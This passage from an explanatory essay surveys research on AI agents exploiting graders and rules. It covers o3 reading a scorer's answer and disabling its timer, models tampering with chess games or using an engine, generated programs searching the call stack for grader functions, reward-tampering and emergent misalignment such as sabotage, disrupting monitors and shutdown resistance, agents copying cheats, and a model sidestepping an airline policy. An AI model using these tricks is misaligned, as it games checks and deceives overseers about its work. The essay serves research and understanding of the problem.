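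The models could have read about many of these attacks in training. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that people had attacked only after March 2025, when the models' training data ended. The best models succeeded on 19 of these, for a total of up to $4.6 million. Two models also examined 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made a profit of about $200.

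As with the agent at the traffic signal, the researchers had made exploitation the agents' goal. The results therefore show that language-model agents can profit from fixed market code, but not that they would try to during an ordinary financial task.

Agents have quickly become better at exploiting smart contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark built from about 120 flaws that security reviews had found in smart contracts. On the tasks that require agents to take money from a contract, OpenAI's best model at the time scored just over 70%, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored just over 30%.

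## What changes when the agent can read the rules?

Most of the agents described so far had to find an exploit by chance before training could reinforce it. An agent built on a language model can sometimes skip that step by reading a component's code or documentation and working out what the component will accept. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of tasks, each in its own text file, and left one file empty. The prompt said that a program would check loosely whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It opened the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

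The model could predict that the trick would work on the scoring program before it submitted anything. An agent can look for gaps in a written company policy in the same way.

### Trial and reading

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in each attempt, an agent that learns by trial needs about 700,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of finding it. The hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes only after about 380 million games. An agent that understands the rule may find the exploit on its first attempt, without an earlier success to learn from.

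The rarity of an exploit is much weaker protection against an agent that can read the rules. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program traced the chain of functions that were running, found the scorer's answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that made the scorer's timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. Random changes to a program would practically never produce this combination.

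An exploit that an agent works out from the code is a guess until the agent tries it, whereas one learned by trial has already earned reward. METR found that o3 often assumed it could reach stored answers to a programming task and wrote code to read them, when there were none. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, agents submitted 132 exploits in 1,300 audited runs, but none earned any reward because the graders had several layers of defence.

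An agent may also be able to reconstruct rules that it cannot read. *RevengeBench* (2026) asks language models to write out an opponent's hidden program after seeing it play games such as poker. In one version the model only watches, while in the other it writes programs to play against the hidden one and force it into situations where the model is unsure how it will act. The second version still takes repeated play, but each game tests a specific guess.

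Models seem to read their opponents' code when they can. In a variant of the programming tournament *CodeClash* (2025) that allowed this, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in nearly every round. Reading an opponent's program can also help the two sides cooperate, since one program can check that the other will keep an agreement. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs for games where the programs can read each other, and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

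### Knowing that the designer would object

Language models can often recognize that they are doing something wrong, unlike the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race. After o3 had planned its trick with the graphics processor, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted.

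Knowing this did not stop o3. On another task, METR tried separate prompts telling it to solve the problem the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each prompt 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the task in most runs. People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who used this kind of exploit. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

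### Does seeing the code make exploits more common?

In METR's tests, o3 exploited its tasks in 0.7% of runs on one collection, HCAST, and in roughly 30% of runs on another, RE-Bench. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to exploit and may also have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software to connect the model to them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seeing the code.

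A smaller experiment separates the two effects of seeing code. Gerson and Aditya, two researchers on an AI safety training programme, had models play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a program that never made a mistake. They noticed that o3 cheated more in games where it had first tried to read the opponent's code. These attempts always failed because the researchers had compiled the code into a form o3 could not read.

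To test whether the attempt itself mattered, Gerson and Aditya restarted the same game 20 times from just before the attempt and 20 times from just after. o3 cheated more often in the restarts from after the attempt. It had learned nothing about the opponent, so the information in the code cannot explain the difference, and they do not know what does. They repeated the procedure on only four games, and GPT-5 did not show the effect. Still, the o3 result gives some support to METR's suspicion that part of the harm comes from starting to think about the code at all.

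An agent can also combine trial and error with reading the rules. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the trained model exploited its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Some of the increase may come from greater skill, because the models without this training often could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything.

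### Chess with an engine in the room

Palisade Research had language models play chess against the engine Stockfish on a computer where the models could also run commands. It found that some tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. A model that edits the saved position exploits the program that keeps the board and declares the winner, which is in effect a grader, and this exploit does not depend on how the opponent plays.

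Gerson and Aditya adapted this experiment for chess and tic-tac-toe, and gave the models an honest alternative to cheating. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss subtracted 1. The model first played a practice game against an opponent it was very unlikely to beat. In the official game, it could buy a hint that revealed the best move.

A win by cheating earned 10 points, while a win with one hint earned 10 minus the deduction for the hint. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro relied more on hints when the deduction was small and cheated more as it grew. When it was 11 points, so that winning with one hint was no better than losing, they almost never took one. A model that only maximized points would have cheated whenever there was any deduction. These models behaved as if cheating carried its own penalty, which a large enough deduction for hints could outweigh. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most and GPT-5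 least, though the researchers ran only 20 games at each deduction.

A more recent experiment tests whether such behaviour is cheating at all. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a chess test that Dean Valentine had run earlier. The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and stated that only a win would score. The chess engine Stockfish was available on the same machine. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

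Hoang then added a short file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out from its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never touched the engine, and lost all five. Next, Hoang tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten new games:

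| How the prompt described what it was testing | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" (original prompt) | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
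| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

On one reading, Astra cheated. A chess test is obviously meant to measure the player's own moves, as Hoang accepts, and a person who secretly used an engine could hardly defend it by calling the rules vague. Astra also didn't mention the engine, which looks bad, although it might have had no reason to if it interpreted the rules as allowing engines.

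Hoang favours the other reading, that the instruction was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably include the tools it had. The prompt also gave the aim as beating the best chess algorithms, which doesn't suggest playing unaided. If Astra had knowingly broken a rule, we might expect it to have broken the clearer version too.

The samples are small but large enough to show that the wording mattered. Five games without the engine are compatible with a true rate of engine use of up to about 45%, since at that rate five such games in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. By the same standard, 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate no lower than about 86%, well above the first range. The later tests used new games for the chosen wordings, so their results do not merely reflect Hoang having picked the wordings that did best by chance out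 of 41.

The experiment cannot show why the wording mattered. Astra may have understood what the examiner wanted but treated anything the prompt did not rule out as permitted. That would explain why it used the engine under the original prompt and stopped once the definition ruled this out. The definition may also have warned Astra that somebody cared where the moves came from. Asking Astra whether the examiner would object, as METR asked o3, would help to separate these explanations, though a model's answer does not prove what guided its play.

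Brendan Long objects in a comment on Hoang's post that an experimenter can try 41 wordings and keep the one that works, but a user needs to know in advance that a model will do what they mean. This seems right on either reading. Still, Astra's response to a clearer prompt is at least better than o3's, because METR's instructions to o3 left no room for misunderstanding and had almost no effect.

In this experiment, too, the agent exploited the grader. The opponent played as it should, and Stockfish would have chosen good moves against any other opponent. The grader counted wins without checking whether Astra had chosen the moves, so the 19 wins were useless as a measure of Astra's own chess, whatever it understood.

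### Programs that look for their grader

Researchers also use language models to search for better algorithms. The model writes a program, a grader runs and scores it, and the model then tries to improve the programs that scored best. The search works by trial and error, but the model can also interpret the code it edits.

One common test problem, CloudCast, asks for a program that plans the cheapest way to send data between cloud providers. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, scored these programs with

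score = 1 / (1 + cost in dollars)

The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Some others scored above 0.015, which would mean a cost below about $66. The researchers read the programs and found that some searched for the grader. One, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the chain of functions that had called it, looking for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use those functions to score possible plans itself, so that it could submit the one with the best score.

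Gemini's planner exploited the grader. Estimating the cost of several plans and picking the cheapest is a legitimate method, but this planner relied on grader functions that exist only during the test and would be unavailable on a real network. The list of likely names also suggests that Gemini was guessing what the grader looked like. If so, knowing how people write such software can partly replace access to the code.

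It is less clear why these programs scored so much better. If the grader was accurate, consulting it should have revealed only plans that really are cheap, which the other programs may have missed. Or the grader may have had a second flaw. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flaw in its version of the same task. The simulator took its prices from information that the program submitted with its plan, not from the network it had given the program, so a program could deliver all the data and be charged a fraction of the true cost. This exploit targets the simulator, although the simulator's output was also the score.

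Oved and colleagues found a cruder exploit in a task about scheduling 300 database transactions. The winning program scheduled only three of them and scored 5.06 times as high as the best program the model had written without search. The grader measured speed and did not check whether the program had scheduled all 300. When the researchers counted only programs that had, the ratio fell to 1.02.

An exploit can arise without anyone having read the grader. A program that skips most of its work may start as an ordinary bug, and the search then favours it because it scores well. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar failure. The programs were supposed to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep, up to a fixed limit, but two kept everything,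 and the grader never checked the limit. Some newer systems therefore have a second agent inspect each program, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes.

### Solar panels in mid-air

A flat solar panel on a roof wastes much of the morning and evening sun because the light arrives at a shallow angle. In 2012, researchers showed that three-dimensional structures could collect several times as much energy from the same area of roof. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) asked a language model to improve on those designs. The model wrote programs that arranged triangular panels inside a box, and a simulator calculated how much energy each arrangement would collect in Boston on one day in June.

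The simulator divides each panel into small cells. Every six simulated minutes, it traces a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun and checks whether another panel is in the way. It then adds up the energy from the cells that are not in shadow.

The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung unsupported in the air, so sunlight could pass under them to the panels below. The highest-scoring design was only the 104th candidate. Brenner and colleagues do not say that the model had read the simulator's code, so it may have needed only its general knowledge and the scores to find these designs.

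The floating panels exploited a flaw in the grader, which rewarded energy without checking whether the structure could stand. Brenner and colleagues treat them as an exploit of the physics, but the optics were correct, since light really would pass under a raised panel. The researchers' coding agent proposed a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows their shared corners. If it cannot reach every panel this way, the design loses most of its score.

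With that check in place, the search found a true exploit of the simulator. Its new designs contained slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The simulator tested for obstacles only at discrete intervals and missed a panel when the gap was too small. Light therefore passed through solid panels, and several panels could collect the same sunlight. A simulator with a finer grid should remove much of this gain but would leave the floating panels as productive as before.

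Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and searched again. The new best structure had the same total panel area as the best-known human design, an open cube. It collected 2.9% more energy than the cube and 2.3 times as much as a flat panel.

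## Does learning one exploit make an agent likelier to use others?

When Brenner and colleagues closed one loophole in their solar-panel grader, the search soon exploited another. The search did not retrain the model, so the second exploit can be explained simply by a second flaw that raised the score. Training, however, changes the agent, so an agent rewarded for one exploit may treat the next flaw differently.

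An agent that learns one exploit could change in three ways. It may become more skilled at exploiting components, become more willing to use the exploits it finds, or start to misbehave in ways unrelated to exploits, such as sabotaging someone's work. People often treat these as a single claim, but the evidence for them is uneven. Skill partly transfers, and willingness often transfers to similar tasks. Wider misconduct has appeared in some experiments but not in others much like them.

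### Rock-paper-scissors against unfamiliar programs

Skill is easiest to study in a game where the only thing to learn is the opponent's habits. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, most of them hand-written, from two competitions held in the early 2000s. A game lasts 1,000 throws, and a program's return is its wins minus its losses. The strongest program had an average return of 288 against the whole set.

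Many of the programs follow simple rules. Copybot throws whatever beats its opponent's previous throw. An agent that has just thrown rock can expect paper and throw scissors, then expect rock and throw paper, and win every round this way. Other programs respond to the opponent's most frequent throw, or follow a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi.

Lanctot and colleagues used IMPALA, one of the algorithms from the Pong tests, to train an agent against a randomly chosen program in each game, and it reached an average return of about 220. They then trained agents against only 33 of the programs and tested them on the other ten. Across 50 different choices of the ten, the agents averaged 120 to 130 against those ten.

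The agents kept a little more than half of their advantage against programs they had never encountered. Most of what they kept came from practice on the other programs, since IMPALA agents that had trained only against each other averaged 16 at best.

In a related test, a neural network learned to predict throws in games among 30 of the programs. It was right 69% of the time in those games and 56% of the time in games among the other 13, compared with 33% for guessing. The unfamiliar programs must therefore share some habits with the familiar ones, and these may be what carried over, but they also have quirks of their own. For example, an agent that has never met the program based on pi has no way of knowing what that program will throw next.

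Skill at exploiting may also come from general ability. Lanctot and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70B, a language model with no training in this game, the history of throws and had it predict the opponent's next throw. Playing the move that beat each prediction earned an average of 201 against all 43 programs, well above what the specialised agents earned against unfamiliar opponents. However, a much smaller model of the same family did badly.

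These programs are meant to be beaten. But an agent that can infer a program's rule from its reactions could use the same ability on a scheduler. Learning one exploit might also make later ones quicker to learn, even if it gives no immediate advantage. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* raises this possibility after finding that models learned to exploit flaws in four training scenarios without being told to cheat.

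### Able to exploit, and willing to

To separate skill from willingness, EleutherAI trained models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others, with and without explicitly asking for exploits in the prompt. After training, Qwen models used the unfamiliar exploits significantly more often only when asked, so they had become more skilled but not more willing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used them significantly more often whether or not they were asked, so they had become more willing as well.

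*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early test of whether learning some exploits makes a model more willing to use others. The researchers trained a language model on tasks where it could earn reward through increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide that it had not finished its work. In the final test, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward, an exploit it had never practised. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. The training did transfer to a new exploit, but only in about one trial in 730, and after tasks that the researchers had arranged to lead up to it.

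In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models by imitation instead of trial and error. They used more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming harmless tasks, such as filling a piece of writing with the words a crude grader counted. For comparison, they trained other models on honest answers to the same requests. The models that had imitated exploits went on to exploit new kinds of task, and they preferred graders who knew less. After training on the exploits, GPT-4.1 also resisted being shut down, which is unrelated to fooling a grader, but not every model developed such wider misconduct.

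These experiments don't show whether a model that discovers exploits itself also becomes more willing to use others. Another team trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on a wide range of flawed coding tasks, without telling either model that the flaws existed. Both models learned to exploit the flaws and then attempted exploits much more often in several unfamiliar environments.

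The transfer was patchy. In a maze task, the model usually did not search the files for the program that calculated its reward, although it successfully exploited the program the few times it looked. The researchers concluded that training had given the models a collection of tricks and a mild readiness to use them. That seems right, since a general drive to maximise reward should have raised the rate of exploits wherever there was reward to gain.

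### From exploits to other misconduct

The strongest case for the third claim is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on something narrow. The researchers told a model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it on Anthropic's coding tasks, where the exploits worked. In unrelated tests, models that had learned to use the exploits also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and faked agreement with the aims of their training.

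Outsiders cannot repeat this exactly because they don't have Claude's parameters or Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, came as close as they could in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave four freely available models programming problems with three known exploits. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any answer, exit with a success code before a test failed, or add a file that changes how the tests run.

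In one version of the experiment, the prompt included a description of the exploits and a request not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and research papers describing the exploits. Control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled.

All four models learned to exploit the tests in the first version, but only the two Olmo models did so after learning about the exploits from documents alone. Six tests then measured wider misconduct. The Olmo models that had trained on the documents gave these results:

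| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages make the misconduct look broader than it was. Excluding the test about framing a colleague lowers the first run's average from 12.8% to 2.4%. The increase over the control was clear for Olmo 32B but less so for Olmo 7B, whose control had also drifted towards misconduct.

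Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone raised misconduct in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seen no such effect. Some of the later misconduct may therefore come from reading about exploits rather than using them. The results for GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, which were given no such documents, fit this explanation. Both models exploited their tasks readily but scored near zero on most of Anthropic's tests. Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, but it had also done so before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers instead trained them to imitate narrow misbehaviour.

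A commenter on the Kimi experiment said they knew of several earlier attempts to produce wider misconduct in this way that had failed and were never published. If so, the published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

### When the training prompt permits the exploit

Anthropic also found that when the training prompt described the exploit as acceptable, the model still learned it but misbehaved much less in other ways. One explanation is that a model rewarded for a forbidden exploit also learns to disregard what people want, whereas a model with permission learns only a way to pass tests.

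Experiments on open models have not confirmed this. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, with prompts that ranged from asking it to exploit the tests to telling it not to. It learned the exploits every time, soonest when the prompt asked for them. But it framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often after training with the permissive prompts, the opposite of what we would expect from Anthropic's result. The differences were not clear-cut, and the model misbehaved too little overall for a protective effect to be easy to see.

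The team that trained GPT-OSS 120b tried the reverse by adding a prompt, partway through training, that condemned exploits as a sign of a broken model. The exploit rate fell briefly, then recovered because exploits still earned reward. Although the model had learned to ignore an emphatic prohibition, its scores for wider misconduct hardly changed.

Good behaviour can also fail to transfer. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of the company's tests. The models misbehaved less on that test but did no better in separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour more widely, although this material did not resemble the test.

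This is only indirect evidence about exploits, but it counts against the idea that every narrow lesson spreads to other behavior. It also fits Anthropic's explanation of the permissive prompts, since in both cases the reason training suggests for an action seems to matter more than how closely the training resembles the test. It makes a low score on a misconduct test hard to interpret if the developer has trained on similar cases.

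### How often current models cheat

Some of the newest models hardly cheat, even though they go through a great deal of reinforcement learning and graders commonly have flaws. This suggests that exploits in training don't always make a model more willing to exploit other tasks. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. It averages the results over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

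| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to explain a range from under 1% to over 60%. Greater skill has evidently not made every model cheat more. The figures don't show whether the better models never learned to exploit their training tasks or learned to and later stopped, so they aren't enough to determine whether willingness to exploit transfers.

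Models cheat more often in tests where cheating is more tempting. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on five OpenAI and Anthropic models that had to break into simulated computer systems. All five cheated, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most would not admit it when asked. The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not only on the model's capabilities. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this view, with rates among 13 older models ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%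 for a DeepSeek model.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 similar tasks under three prompts. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of apparent successes involved it. Under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. The cheating that remained involved fewer web searches and more probing of the test's own infrastructure. Models denied one exploit may have turned to another, which would be evidence of a general willingness to cheat. But the mix would also shift if the prompt was better at stopping web searches than probing.

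Some models may also cheat less because they recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended flaw in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and they concern only a few tasks, but they suggest that Fable's 4.1% in the tracker may be lower than its rate in ordinary work.

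### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Exploits can also spread between agents without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. For example, if the task is to add two numbers and a faulty test expects 2 + 2 to be 5, an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for those inputs. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

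Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, in which code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from agents having reason to think cheating was allowed. Single agents with nobody to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions mentioned that code which passed the visible tests was accepted. Team agents with an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. When the record included a cheat along with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

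Agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved, so permission cannot be the whole explanation. In one experiment, a reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats went on to cheat. Agents can learn how to pass the faulty test from a recorded cheat, however it is labeled, so seeing one can make them able to cheat as well as willing to.

Vaid also tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would cheat on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of them did, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In another experiment, a single planted cheat spread through networks of 256 agents, and three rounds later 30% of agents in networks without warnings were cheating. On their second problem,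 all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models' parameters never changed, so the tendency to cheat lasted mainly as long as the conversation that contained the example.

Models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it and reported the faulty test every time. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models code from agents that had learned to cheat. Most of the freely available models almost never copied the exploits, and the researchers note that copying takes both the ability to carry out an exploit and the willingness to use it. In their tests, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5, so neither company's models are consistently more resistant.

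Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents have also shared exploits without one being planted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to stay isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark tried to deceive its automatic scorer. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

### From coding exercises to coupled systems

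Most of the evidence about willingness and misconduct comes from coding exercises, which only partly resemble a shared network or a market. A grader is a rule-based component, and its link to the agent is simple because the agent's code determines the verdict, which determines the reward. But a grader usually evaluates each submission independently, while a scheduler or congestion controller carries its state from one moment to the next, so exploiting it may mean accepting a loss now to change how it behaves later. Exiting the program before a test fails also works on almost any programming problem, whereas the agent in the German electricity market had to learn when its own loads would strain the local lines.

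The exercises also rarely include another party whom the exploit harms. Their instructions often explicitly forbid the exploit, so a model that uses it disregards a rule it has read, and that disregard may be what spreads to other behaviour. An agent that bids for electricity may never receive such a rule, and many of the agents in games, networks and markets could not understand one. Only the claim about skill makes sense for a Pong player or a congestion controller, and the air hockey and Pong results suggest that skill at exploiting one opponent's habits can be very narrow.

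A language-model agent that learns to exploit a coding exercise could in principle become more willing to exploit a market, but none of these experiments trained an agent on one and tested it in the other. The team that trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 came closest. It built a separate environment to test whether a model would speed up a calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed, which resembles exploiting a scheduler. The model exploited this environment more as its training on other tasks went on, but it mostly stayed within its processor allowance and exploited the timer instead. It did long calculations in advance and reused the results while the clock was running.

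## Will the same pressure reach human institutions?

Airlines, tax offices and stock exchanges also work by written rules, and some people expect learned agents to exploit these much as they exploit game scripts and schedulers. The best-known argument comes from Bruce Schneier, whose definition of a hack covers tax codes as well as computers. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, predicted that AI will eventually find vulnerabilities in all sorts of social, economic and political systems and exploit them at unprecedented speed, scale and scope. As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

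1. Institutions run partly on fixed rules.
2. Those rules have loopholes, which allow outcomes that the rule-makers meant to prevent.
3. Agents earn rewards for outcomes that the rules govern.
4. Agents can search for loopholes faster than institutions can repair them.

Conclusion: Agents will exploit institutions, and the institutions will not keep up.

### How well the premises hold up

Institutions run only partly on fixed rules. A tax office's software calculates everyone's tax in the same way, but an official chooses which returns to audit, and a judge may decide that a scheme is a sham. Of these, only the software is a rule-based component. An agent might learn to predict the official, but the official can also learn about the agent and adapt, which makes an exploit hard to repeat.

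People already make a living from loopholes. In a talk reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), Schneier joked that tax accountants and tax attorneys are the tax code's black-hat hackers. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) concerns flaws in the law that lawyers have missed and that could cause serious disruption. The term comes from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The paper's main example comes from Australia, whose constitution has barred citizens of other countries from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members discovered that they held a second citizenship, and the High Court ruled that the deputy prime minister and four other politicians had been ineligible.

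*Legal Zero-Days* argues that such flaws are more common than its researchers first expected, because law has no automated tests and several jurisdictions often overlap. It describes a future scenario in which an AI system collects these flaws and uses them to invalidate AI safety laws or paralyse a regulator. No agent in the study exploited, broke or misunderstood a real law, and the models of 2025 could not reliably find serious flaws. The Australian case was also milder than this scenario, since by-elections and recounts filled the empty seats and the government carried on.

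The premise about rewards is true of the agents in simulated markets and of the simulated workers who alternated their incomes to save tax, because training rewarded them with money. It is less clearly true of language-model agents, because much of their reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can grade, such as coding. A company can ask a model to lower its tax bill, but the request doesn't change the model's parameters. The pressure would have to come from training in simulated institutions or from a tendency to exploit rules that the model learned on other tasks. The transfer experiments gave only patchy support for the second possibility.

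The claim about speed is that AI will find loopholes quickly and institutions will fix them slowly. *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2021) quotes Schneier asking what might happen if someone gave an AI the entire US tax code and told it to find every way to pay less. An agent can certainly read the code faster than an accountant, but any loophole it finds is only a guess about what officials and judges will accept, and o3's guesses about its graders were often wrong. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* contrasts software companies, which can release a fix quickly, with human systems, which change much more slowly. This seems right for legislation, though a company can reword its own refund policy in an afternoon. Schneier also notes, in a post for the Belfer Center, that defenders such as software companies could search their own code for flaws before releasing it. A legislature could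 presumably do the same with a bill.

People already search for loopholes, so agents would make the most difference where searching is currently too expensive. If an adviser charges £1,000 for work that saves a household £200 a year, few households will pay for it. If an agent can do the same work for £5, most might. The loophole would cost the treasury £200,000 a year if a thousand households used it, and £2 billion if ten million did. For this reason, scale seems a bigger worry than speed.

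### A ticket that cannot be changed

Anthropic reported a clear example in November 2025, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The model was taking τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra in which a language model plays a customer-service worker. It talks to simulated customers and operates the company's software, and it has to follow the company's policy. In the airline part of the test, three rules mattered:

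- Passengers cannot change flights on a basic economy ticket.
- Passengers can change their cabin class, even on a basic economy ticket.
- Passengers with any other kind of ticket can change their flights.

When a customer with a basic economy ticket asked for a different flight, the grader expected the model to refuse. Opus 4.5 found a way to agree:

1. It upgraded the ticket from basic economy to economy, and the customer paid the difference.
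2. The ticket was no longer basic economy, so the model changed the flight.
3. If the customer wished, it moved the ticket back to basic economy.

Each step follows the policy, but together the steps produce a result it forbids. The model also found the cruder route of canceling the booking and making a new one for the desired dates, which it reasoned was not a modification.

Here the model exploited a rule without breaking it. How badly this defeated the rule's purpose depends on why an airline would have such a rule. If the aim is to charge more for flexibility, a customer who upgrades and stays upgraded has paid for it, and the airline has lost nothing. The loophole would then be downgrading afterwards, if the airline refunds the difference. Cancelling and rebooking costs the airline money only if it refunds the first ticket. Anthropic called the upgrade route legitimate in its launch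 announcement, but concluded in the system card that the model had acted against the policy's apparent intent.

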